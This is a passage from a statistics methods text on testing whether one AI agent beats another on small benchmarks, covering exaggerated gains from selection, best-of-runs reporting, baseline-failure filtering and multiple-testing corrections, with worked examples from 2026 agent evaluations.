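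Similar problems can arise when the ceiling is not 100%. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) scored agents on seven machine-learning research competitions, on a scale where a simple baseline solution scores 0 and the best human entry scores 100. The leading agent averaged 9.3. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7 on one competition and averaged −5.2 overall. On the other six, it averaged 9.7 and the leading agent averaged 9.9. Such a scale has no lower limit, so one bad result can outweigh all the others, particularly if the best human entry was only slightly better than the baseline.

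## How selection exaggerates gains from low baselines

A reported gain can exceed the true gain on every scale if researchers report it because it came out large. They may publish only significant comparisons, report the best of several runs, or test the new agent only on tasks that the baseline has already failed. Any of these practices can make one of two equally good agents look better than the other.

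### The smallest significant gain

For a result to be significant under the exact McNemar test, a new agent must win at least six more tasks than it loses. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* calls the smallest effect that can reach significance the critical effect size. A six-task gain is 12 percentage points on a 50-task benchmark, 7.5 points on 80 tasks and 1.2 points on 500.

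A baseline with a 5% success rate solves 2.5 of 50 tasks on average, so a gain of at least six tasks is a relative gain of at least 240%. In a single run, the minimum would be 300% if the baseline solved two tasks or 200% if it solved three. A reader who sees only significant results from such a benchmark will therefore see very large relative gains, even if the true improvement is tiny.

The table assumes that the true success rates are 5% for the baseline and 10% for the new agent, and that the new agent solves everything the baseline solves. The true gain is then 5 points.

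| Tasks | Smallest significant gain | Power | Average significant gain | Average divided by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 4% | 12.8 points | 2.6 |
| 80 | 7.5 points | 21% | 8.6 points | 1.7 |
| 100 | 6 points | 38% | 7.2 points | 1.4 |
| 500 | 1.2 points | over 99% | 5.0 points | 1.0 |

With 50, 80 or 100 tasks, an observed gain must be larger than the true gain to be significant. The mid-p and asymptotic tests require fewer wins for significance, so selecting significant results exaggerates gains somewhat less with those tests.

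### The exaggeration ratio and wrong-sign errors

The last column of the table is the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error, which *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines as the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. For a normally distributed estimate, the ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power is below about 50%.

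Card and colleagues calculated the ratio for paired accuracy comparisons by adding a step to their power simulation. In their example with a true gain of 2 points on 500 questions, the ratio was 1.9, so a typical significant result would show a gain of about 4 points. With 2,000 questions, the ratio fell to 1.1.

*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses the results of 23,747 medical trials to estimate the actual power of such trials. The median was 13%, which corresponds to an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9.

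That curve is based on a normal distribution and slightly overstates the exaggeration for an exact test on a small benchmark. If agents with success rates of 5% and 10% have independent outcomes on 80 tasks, the exact test has 14% power and an exaggeration ratio of 2.3, while the normal curve gives about 2.8 for the same power. The exact test's ratio is lower because the test is conservative and needs a larger true gain to reach the same power. If the observed rates in the running example were the true ones, significant results would show an average gain of 10.5 points instead of the true 7.5, a ratio of 1.4.

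A significant result can also favour the wrong agent. Gelman and Carlin call this a type S (sign) error and find that it becomes a problem when power is below about 10%. Suppose two agents have independent outcomes and true success rates of 5% and 6%. On 80 tasks, the exact test would be significant in only 2.4% of experiments, and 19% of those significant results would favour the weaker agent. The significant differences would average 9.5 points in absolute size, although the true difference is 1 point.

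A low baseline limits these errors, because the baseline seldom solves enough tasks to produce a significant result in its favour. They cannot occur if the new agent solves every task the baseline solves.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that researchers should replace the exaggeration ratio with the critical effect size or an estimate corrected for selection. Lakens questioned in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025) whether Gelman still recommended the measures for regular use. Gelman replied that he did, mainly because they help explain what happens when people select results for significance.

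The critical effect size is easier to report because it requires no assumption about the true gain. But on 80 tasks it is 7.5 points whether the true gain is 5 points or 15, even though selection barely exaggerates a 15-point gain. Only the exaggeration ratio distinguishes these cases, and calculating it requires a plausible true gain based on evidence from outside the experiment.

### Publishing everything, repeating, or shrinking

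A significance test cannot detect this kind of exaggeration, because it comes from selecting results that pass the test. A team can avoid it without extra runs by declaring the comparison in advance and publishing the gain and its interval whatever the p-value, even when the result is disappointing.

A second experiment gives an unbiased estimate if the researchers report it regardless of the outcome. But if they base its sample size on the inflated first result, the sample will be too small. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, describes how medical researchers who do this recruit too few patients and then conclude that the first finding failed to replicate.

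The same could easily happen with agents. In the 80-task row of the table, a team with a typical significant result would estimate a gain of 8.6 points. The usual power formula would then give a sample size of about 84 tasks for the follow-up, but the true gain of 5 points requires about 150. On 84 tasks, the exact test would have only 24% power.

Shrinkage needs no new runs. It reduces an estimate towards zero, with a larger reduction for noisier estimates. In the simplest version, true gains vary around zero with standard deviation τ, the estimate has standard error s, and the researcher multiplies the observed gain by

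τ² / (τ² + s²).

In the running example, s is 3.4 points. If the true gains from similar changes to agents had a standard deviation of 3 points, the multiplier would be 0.43, and the best estimate of the gain would be 3.2 points instead of 7.5.

The difficulty is choosing τ. van Zwet and colleagues estimated the distribution of true effects, relative to their standard errors, from their collection of trials. Applying their distribution to the running example would shrink the gain to about 4.9 points, but there is no reason to expect gains from new scaffolds to resemble the effects of medical treatments. A comparable archive of agent experiments would have to include failures, because if it contained only published successes, typical gains would look too large and the estimates would shrink too little.

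### The best of several runs

Suppose the new agent is secretly identical to the baseline, and both have a 5% chance of solving each of 80 tasks. A researcher runs the baseline once, runs the new agent several times and reports its best run. The baseline solves four tasks on average. If F(k) is the probability that one run solves at most k tasks, the best of K runs solves an average of

[1 − F(0)ᴷ] + [1 − F(1)ᴷ] + … + [1 − F(79)ᴷ]

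tasks, which gives these results:

| Runs of the new agent | Average tasks solved in the best run | Average reported gain | Gain relative to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | none | none |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.4 points | 27% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 2.1 points | 42% |
| 5 | 6.4 | 2.9 points | 59% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 4.0 points | 80% |

These figures assume that scores vary between runs as much as a 5% success rate allows. If the agent solved the same four tasks in every run, picking the best run would not raise its score.

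*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The study entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising, and one pair is not enough to estimate the average advantage. But a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving the model. Some developers had far more than two chances, and the study found 27 private models from Meta on the site in early 2025.

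A significance test rules out many of these false gains, but not reliably. With one run of each agent, the exact test wrongly shows the new agent to be better in 0.9% of experiments. If the researcher can choose among ten runs, the chance that at least one is significantly better than the baseline is about 6%. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons fixes this, but the reported gain is still 4 points too high on average.

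Averaging the new agent's runs instead of choosing one corrects this exaggeration and requires no new runs. Running the baseline as many times as the new agent also makes the baseline's score more precise, but each repetition requires 80 more runs.

### Choosing among variants

Averaging is not enough when the candidates are different prompts or scaffolds, because the researcher must choose one. The winner is probably better than most of the others, but its score is too high on average because candidates that got lucky are more likely to win.

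Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the tasks, found the top agent on that subset, and measured how far its subset score exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries, the top two entries tied at 79.2%, with an estimated bias of 0.9 points. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

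The bias was larger on small benchmarks. Two of the 14 benchmarks had only 50 tasks, and their top scores were too high by an estimated 3.1 and 3.9 points. As a check, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The leaders' scores fell by an average of 2.4 points, and the correction reduced this discrepancy to 0.7 points. The correction covers only the choice among published entries, because the leaderboard has no record of versions that developers tried but didn't submit.

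Comparing a tuned agent with a fixed default is closer to the usual baseline experiment. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts for 11 models and compared the winners with a default prompt on maths and law questions. When they chose and scored the winner on the same questions, its score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value across the four combinations of subject and search method. In the worst combination, the comparison with the default favoured the wrong prompt in 29 of 44 cases.

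These figures probably overstate the bias. The reference value is a weighted average over all candidate prompts, and a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The best prompt may really be better than this average, so part of the gap could be genuine improvement.

Researchers can remove this bias with a held-out confirmation set. They choose a variant using some of the tasks, then compare it with the baseline on the remaining tasks. Card and colleagues found that this works well on a large question-answering benchmark. Among 143 successive leaderboard entries, 19 had improved enough on the validation questions to predict at least 80% power on the test questions. Of these, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test questions, close to the predicted rate.

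On a small benchmark, setting tasks aside for confirmation greatly reduces power. If a researcher used 40 of the 80 tasks to choose a variant and 40 to confirm it, the smallest significant gain would double to 15 points. With wins and losses as common as in the running example, the power of the exact test would fall from 44% to 9%. The researcher could instead choose a variant on all 80 tasks, then rerun it and the baseline on the same tasks. This takes 160 more runs and removes any advantage the variant got from lucky runs during selection, but the variant may still suit these tasks better than other tasks of the same kind.

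### Keeping only the tasks that the baseline failed

Researchers sometimes remove the tasks a baseline can solve, to make a benchmark harder or to study how agents recover from failure. A new agent can then appear to outperform the baseline even when it is no better.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks. The baseline solves 100 of them half the time and never solves the others, so its true success rate is 5%. One run solves about 50 tasks, and the researcher keeps only the 950 or so that it failed. The recorded baseline on these tasks is 0%, because the researcher selected them for that result. But they include about 50 tasks that the baseline solves half the time, so a second run would solve about 25. If the researcher treated the second run as a new agent's, the success rate would appear to have improved from 0% to about 2.6%.

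This is regression to the mean: results chosen because they were unusually bad tend to be closer to average when someone repeats the measurement. How strong it is depends on how the baseline's successes are spread over the tasks:

| Baseline with a true success rate of 5% | Tasks left after one run | Tasks solved on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves 50 tasks, never the rest | 950 | 0 |
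| Solves 100 tasks half the time, never the rest | about 950 | about 25 |
| Has a 5% chance on every task | about 950 | about 48 |

A significance test makes the problem worse. The recorded baseline has no successes on the remaining tasks, so the new agent cannot lose on any of them. With 25 wins and no losses, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.00000006. Adding more tasks would make the false result more significant.

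A milder filter exaggerates gains less. *OmniStepBench* (2026) ran one model three times on its single-step tasks and removed the tasks that the model solved every time. In the example with 100 half-solved tasks, this rule would leave a recorded success rate of 3.8%, and new runs of the same agent would give 4.4%.

Real agents solve many tasks only some of the time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, 45 sometimes and 28 never. Based on these counts, a second run would solve about one in six of the tasks that a first run fails. The agent's average success rate was 68%, so this is not an estimate for weak baselines.

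### Running the baseline again

The remedy is to discard the runs used for filtering and rerun the baseline on the remaining tasks. In the example, this requires 950 more runs. The baseline would also solve about 25 of the 950 tasks, and the false gain would disappear.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included this control in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, a study of whether a coding agent benefits from information about its failed attempt. GPT-5.4 mini made 449 attempts at 75 Python bugs and failed 181 times. Running the agent again with the same prompt fixed 29.8% of the failures. The most successful form of memory, which combined a written lesson with a summary of the test results, fixed 39.8%. Trying again accounted for three quarters of this gain of almost 40 points over the recorded baseline of zero. The four forms of memory improved on a plain rerun by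 between 5.5 and 9.9 points, and none of these gains was significant after correction for multiple testing. The control cost about $0.02 per failure, or less than $4 in total.

The same study shows the value of declaring an analysis in advance. In one alternative analysis, which dropped retries that ran out of room for input, the agent that saw its old transcript gained 13.3 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.013. A team that chose its analysis after seeing the results could have published that as its main result. Ye and colleagues gave it no weight because retries with the transcript ran out of room more often, so dropping them favoured the transcript.

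Plain reruns fix fewer failures when the baseline is weak. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems once on each of 200 web tasks and kept 536 failures from the 600 runs. They tried three methods that restarted the whole task, one of them a plain rerun. The best fixed 6.9% of the failures within three attempts, even though the model ran at temperature 0. Their own method, which intervened at a suspicious step, fixed 20.1% with one attempt, but only about 13 points of that is an advantage over restarting. That is still substantial, especially since the restarts had three attempts.

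A fresh control can even reverse a conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small coding models on 378 short programming tasks. One model solved 56.6% of them on the first attempt. With up to eight retries on its failures and feedback from the tests, it solved 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. But with the same number of retries and no feedback, it solved 74.9%. The feedback therefore lowered its success rate, probably because the model kept making small edits to its original faulty program. A McNemar test against the single attempt could not have revealed this, because retrying only the failures produced 46 wins and made losses impossible.

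Keeping only the tasks that the baseline failed can favor the new agent even if both agents are run again. Suppose the baseline always solves one set of 50 tasks out of 1,000, and the new agent always solves a different 50. On the 950 tasks that the baseline failed, the new agent wins 50 to 0, however often both agents are rerun. That result is correct for those 950 tasks, but the agents tie on the original benchmark. To compare them on the original benchmark, the researcher has to keep all the tasks, or at least choose them without using either agent's results. If the aim is to save money, a third agent could do the filtering, preferably one not closely related to either.

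## How published agent comparisons have used these tests

The five cases in this section date from 2026. Each shows what a particular test could and could not establish. They are not a representative sample of the field, so they cannot show how common any practice is.

### Three research agents on 70 consulting tasks

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) compared three agents that search the web, read a client's files and write a report. The agents were OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research. Each agent attempted each task once. A former consultant graded every report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as accuracy and format. Each report was also tested against about 15 pass-or-fail checks. To be acceptable, a report had to pass at least 80% of the checks, average at least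 2.5 on the criteria and score above zero on each criterion.

The paper's discussion of significance gives acceptance rates of 9.5% for o3, 9.5% for Claude and 21.4% for Gemini. It then reports exact McNemar tests on 70 tasks:

| Pair | Both accepted | Only first accepted | Only second accepted | Neither accepted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude | 1 | 10 | 8 | 51 | 0.815 |
| o3 and Gemini | 3 | 8 | 6 | 53 | 0.791 |
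| Claude and Gemini | 0 | 9 | 9 | 52 | 1.000 |

These counts don't match the quoted rates. In the table, o3 had 11 acceptable reports out of 70 (15.7%), while Claude and Gemini had 9 each (12.9%). A rate of 9.5% is impossible with 70 tasks, because 6 successes would be 8.6% and 7 would be 10%. The quoted rates come from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 42 tasks and 4, 4 and 9 acceptable reports. The later version gives rates that match the table elsewhere, so the tests are correct and the percentages beside them are out of date.

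Because of the mix-up, a reader would think that Gemini's lead of 12 percentage points was not significant on 70 tasks, but the real gaps on those tasks were two tasks, two tasks and none. The 12-point lead came from the original 42 tasks, and it would not have been significant there either. Only three of those tasks had two acceptable reports, so the best possible split between Gemini and o3 was 6 against 1, with an exact p-value of 0.125. On the larger set, Gemini dropped from first place to joint last.

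With only 70 tasks, the tests could detect only a very large difference. Given the observed numbers of disagreements, a significant result in any of the three comparisons required a lead of ten tasks, or 14 percentage points, which is more than the entire acceptance rate of Claude or Gemini. Pairing hardly helped, because the agents seldom succeeded on the same tasks. Claude and Gemini never both produced an acceptable report for the same task, whereas about one such overlap would be expected if their outcomes were independent. Asthana and colleagues rightly say that the paired tests do not support their ranking by acceptance rate.

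### What a graded score adds and changes

The benchmark also has a graded score from 0 to 100. Half the score is the share of checks passed and half is the average grade, but a zero on any criterion reduces the score to zero. On the 70 tasks, o3 averaged about 61, Gemini 52 and Claude 39. Asthana and colleagues consider these differences better supported than the differences in acceptance, because the gaps are larger relative to the sampling variation. The 95% interval for o3's average runs from 55.1 to 67.5, well above Claude's average.

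The graded score has more power because it uses more of the tasks. o3 and Claude differed in acceptance on only 18 tasks. The graded score can also reflect differences between their reports on the 51 tasks where both were rejected, and some of those reports were much worse than others.

The acceptance rate estimates the share of reports a client could use, while the average score also gives credit for improving a report that remains unusable. On the original 42 tasks, Gemini had more than twice as many acceptable reports as o3, but o3 had the higher average score, 62.6 against 56.9. On those figures, a company that discards every unacceptable report should have preferred Gemini, though the evidence for its lead in acceptable reports was weak.

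A graded score also depends on choices that don't affect acceptance. All 57 reports with a zero on some criterion had also failed another condition, so the rule about zeros changed no acceptance decision. But in the graded score, the rule increased o3's lead over Claude from 11 points to about 22. The paper reports averages with and without the rule, which is good practice, but choosing one of them as the main outcome before seeing any results would be better still.

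On 38 of the original 42 tasks, the highest-scoring report was also the one the expert named as the best, which is some evidence that the score measures quality. The evidence is weaker because the same expert supplied the grades. A graded score is still a sensible second outcome for a hard benchmark, provided nobody presents a significant difference in it as a difference in the number of tasks solved. A sign-flip test on the mean would suit the score better than the Wilcoxon test, because the rule about zeros can make the differences very skewed.

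### Fifteen tests on 268 questions

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions that describe something without naming it and ask for a calculation about it, such as the air pressure at the top of a mountain. It evaluates six models three times on 268 questions. The evaluation instructions mention no tools, and the failure analysis describes models recalling figures from memory, so the results probably concern language models on their own rather than agents.

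For the significance tests, a model solved a question if it was right in at least two of three runs:

| Model | Average of three runs | Solved by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 54 (20.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.4% | 46 (17.2%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.9% | 44 (16.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6% | 26 (9.7%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | 21 (7.8%) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.8% | 17 (6.3%) |

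Voting lowered every rate except Claude's, so Claude's lead over Gemini grew from 1.7 to 3.0 points. The tests therefore apply to a slightly different gap from the one in the main results.

Six models give 15 pairwise comparisons, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple testing. A correction would have made little difference here. At least eight of the nine comparisons between the top three models and the bottom three had p-values below 0.001, well under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The six comparisons within those groups had p-values from 0.095 to 0.868, so they were not significant even without a correction.

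The paper doesn't report the discordant counts or the version of McNemar's test used, but readers can work out both. GPT-5.2 solved nine more questions than Mistral, with a p-value of 0.095. The continuity-corrected formula gives 0.095 for discordant counts of 16 and 7, while the exact test gives 0.093. The other p-values above 0.05 also fit the continuity-corrected version. Claude and Gemini must have disagreed on 36 questions, split 22 to 14. A less conservative version of the test would not have made any of the six results significant.

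With 36 disagreements on 268 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 percentage points. So the benchmark was large enough to distinguish models scoring 20% from models scoring 10%, but not to rank models scoring 20%, 17% and 16%.

### Correcting for many tests

Correction matters more for *SudoBench*, which reports 270 tests. Each task consists of two nearly identical requests, one authorized and one not, and a model passes only if it carries out the first and refuses the second. In the baseline condition, the model isn't told who is allowed to do what, so the two requests look the same to it and it can pass only through random variation between runs. It passes 5.8% of tasks on average. The other conditions add a label showing who wrote each document, a list of permissions, or both. With both, the average rises to 49%.

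The benchmark has three families of 45 tasks. For each of ten models, it compares three conditions with the baseline on each family, using one run and an exact McNemar test. That makes 90 tests of the pass rate, and another 180 tests cover the authorized and unauthorized requests separately.

*SudoBench* applies no correction for multiple comparisons because its main conclusions rest on patterns across many results. This reasoning is sound for its broad conclusion that the added information helps. If none of the 90 comparisons involved a real difference, at most 4.5 would be significant on average, but 63 were. As a check, the paper also applies a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/90 = 0.00056, which requires at least 12 wins even when there are no losses, and 51 results still pass. It does not pool the ten models into one test, which would have counted every task ten times.

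The argument is weaker for claims about a single model. GPT-5.4 has nine tests, listed here from smallest to largest p-value. The three families differ in where the request comes from: the user, a document whose author may be unverified, or a document from a verified colleague who may be asking for too much.

| Rank | Who asks | Information added | Wins and losses | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
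|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Permissions | 24–0 | 0.0000001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 2 | User | Both | 17–0 | 0.00002 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
| 3 | Document author | Source label | 14–1 | 0.0010 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| 4 | Colleague | Both | 15–2 | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
| 5 | Colleague | Permissions | 15–3 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| 6 | Document author | Both | 11–2 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
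| 7 | Document author | Permissions | 8–1 | 0.0391 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
| 8 | Colleague | Source label | 0–3 | 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
| 9 | User | Source label | 2–0 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, seven results are significant. The three usual corrections give three different answers:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and four results pass. This limits the chance of even one false alarm among the nine tests to 5%.
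- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, then 0.05/7, and stops at the first failure. Five results pass.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the p-value at rank k with k × 0.05/9, finds the last rank that passes, and accepts everything up to that rank. Six results pass, and the seventh misses by 0.0002.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. It can relax the threshold after each result that passes because there is one fewer null hypothesis to protect against. It never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni, except that a single threshold is easier to explain.

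The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of significant results that are false positives. It suits a search through many variants, where a few false positives are acceptable because the selected variants will be tested again. It is less suitable when a headline claim will rest on one result. Its guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. GPT-5.4's tests share baseline runs within each family, so the guarantee does not strictly hold, although the method usually works well with such data.

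The answer also depends on which tests are corrected together. If the claim concerns only GPT-5.4, correcting for nine tests is reasonable. If a researcher searched all ten models for the most interesting result, the correction should cover 90 tests, and only the first two rows would pass Bonferroni. The last two rows would fail under any correction method, because an exact test with two or three disagreements cannot be significant even without correction.

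### Leaving out the small benchmarks

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains language models to notice and correct their own mistakes and compares them with models trained by an earlier method, Step-DPO. These are models rather than agents, but the statistical problem is the same. The paper applied one-sided exact McNemar tests to two benchmarks with 5,000 and 1,319 questions. It ran no tests on two smaller benchmarks, with 385 and 272 questions, on the grounds that McNemar's test was underpowered and less reliable on them.

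The first reason is sound for non-significant results, since a test with low power often misses real differences. The second is mistaken because the exact test limits the false-positive rate for any number of questions, so a significant result on 272 questions is valid evidence of a difference.

One of the untested results would have been significant. On the 272-question benchmark, Qwen2-7B-SFT answered 43 questions correctly (15.8%) after Step-DPO and 65 (23.9%) after the new training. Even if the two versions never solved the same problem, which is the worst case for the test, the split would be 65 to 43, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

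This is the largest of 28 such gaps on the two small benchmarks, so it also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. The result would meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0018 if both versions answered at least about 29 of the same questions correctly. That much overlap seems likely for two versions of one model, but readers cannot check it without the discordant counts.

The omission matters because the paper draws conclusions from the small benchmarks. It highlights gains of 10.9 and 8.8 points for a model specialized in mathematics, measured against that model before either kind of training. The gains over Step-DPO are 1.3 and 1.1 points, or five and three problems.

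Discordant counts would also help readers check the tests that the paper did report. On GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school maths questions, one model scored 86.2% after Step-DPO and 86.6% after the new training, and the paper marks the difference as significant. These rates correspond to 1,137 and 1,142 correct answers. With a lead of five, a one-sided exact test is significant only if the discordant questions split 5 to 0, so the two versions must have agreed on all the other 1,314 questions. That much agreement is hard to believe. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of its results changed, which would be about 17 questions here, so the mark of significance is probably an error.

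### 325 pairs on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five runs per task. Its public leaderboard data from 2026 can be used to compare 26 agents, which form 325 pairs. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, combined with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, finds no significant difference in 23% of these pairs, or about 75. It finds a significant difference in only one of the 25 pairs of agents ranked next to each other.

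Most of these agents do not have low success rates. Those in fifth to thirteenth place all solve between 62% and 67% of tasks. But the benchmark has about as many tasks as the running example, which has 80, and its results show that many repeated runs do not make up for having few tasks. The leaderboard data contain 52,104 runs, but the correlation between runs of the same agent on the same task is mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. With five runs per task, this gives a design effect of 3.0 to 4.2, so correct intervals should be 1.7 to 2.0 times as wide as intervals that treat every run as independent. The actual analysis found that they were about twice as wide.

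The result for neighbours is less alarming than it looks, because sorting agents by score puts the most similar ones next to each other. Neighbours are therefore the hardest pairs to tell apart on any leaderboard.

Claude Opus 4.5's success rate varied by 15 points across four scaffolds, far more than the typical gap between adjacent leaderboard entries. This does not show that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice of model, because it compares the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds with the smallest gaps on the leaderboard. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are better evidence that scaffolds matter, because its success rate differed by 22 points between only two scaffolds. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate varied by just 4 points across four.

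### A non-significant difference is not a tie

A non-significant result means that zero is a plausible value for the difference, but other values may be equally plausible. The tests therefore don't show that the 23% of pairs the bootstrap did not separate are statistically equivalent, and they don't support Lee and colleagues' description of their top three models as a "statistical tie". Confidence intervals show the range of plausible differences. The first two rows use the simple paired formula, and *SudoBench* reports the third, a bootstrap interval for Grok 4.20 when it receives both kinds of information.

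| Comparison | Observed difference | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini, consulting tasks | 0 points | 1.00 | −12 to 12 points |
| Claude and Gemini, DRBencher | 3.0 points | 0.24 | −1.4 to 7.4 points |
| Grok with and without added information, SudoBench | 11.1 points | 0.23 | −2.2 to 24.4 points |

In the first row, the agents had the same number of acceptable reports and the p-value is the highest possible, but the true difference could still be almost as large as either agent's acceptance rate. The second row gives fairly good evidence that Gemini is not much better than Claude, but Claude could easily be several points better. The third row is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a very large gain.

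Correcting for multiple tests makes a nonsignificant result even weaker evidence that two agents are equal. The correction makes differences harder to declare, so a corrected analysis always finds at least as many apparent ties as an uncorrected one. The number of apparent ties also depends on the size of the benchmark. As with Kotawala's unresolved pairs, the 23% on Terminal-Bench would probably shrink if the same agents were tested on more tasks.

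To show that two agents are practically equivalent, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new agent is worse by at least the margin and one to rule out that it is better by at least the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the agents are equivalent within that margin. In practice, this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

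For Claude and Gemini on the consulting tasks, the 90% interval is about ±10 points, which is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points. If the two agents were equal and still disagreed on 26% of tasks, a study would need about 880 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin. The running example is also too small, since its 90% interval would be about ±5.8 points even if its eight disagreements had split evenly.

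A low baseline makes the equivalence margin hard to choose. Agents with success rates of 1% and 4% are equivalent within 5 points, although one solves four times as many tasks. A margin of 1 point would be more meaningful, but it requires 25 times as many tasks as a margin of 5 points at the same disagreement rate.

Many comparisons together can sometimes support a claim of no effect when a single test cannot. *SudoBench* reports that labelling a document's source has no significant effect on the two families of tasks where the source is irrelevant. The individual results are imprecise, and one model's interval runs from −13 to 20 points, but the average effect across the ten models is about −1 point in one family and +1 point in the other. An effect would also be surprising, because the correct answer in those tasks does not depend on the label.
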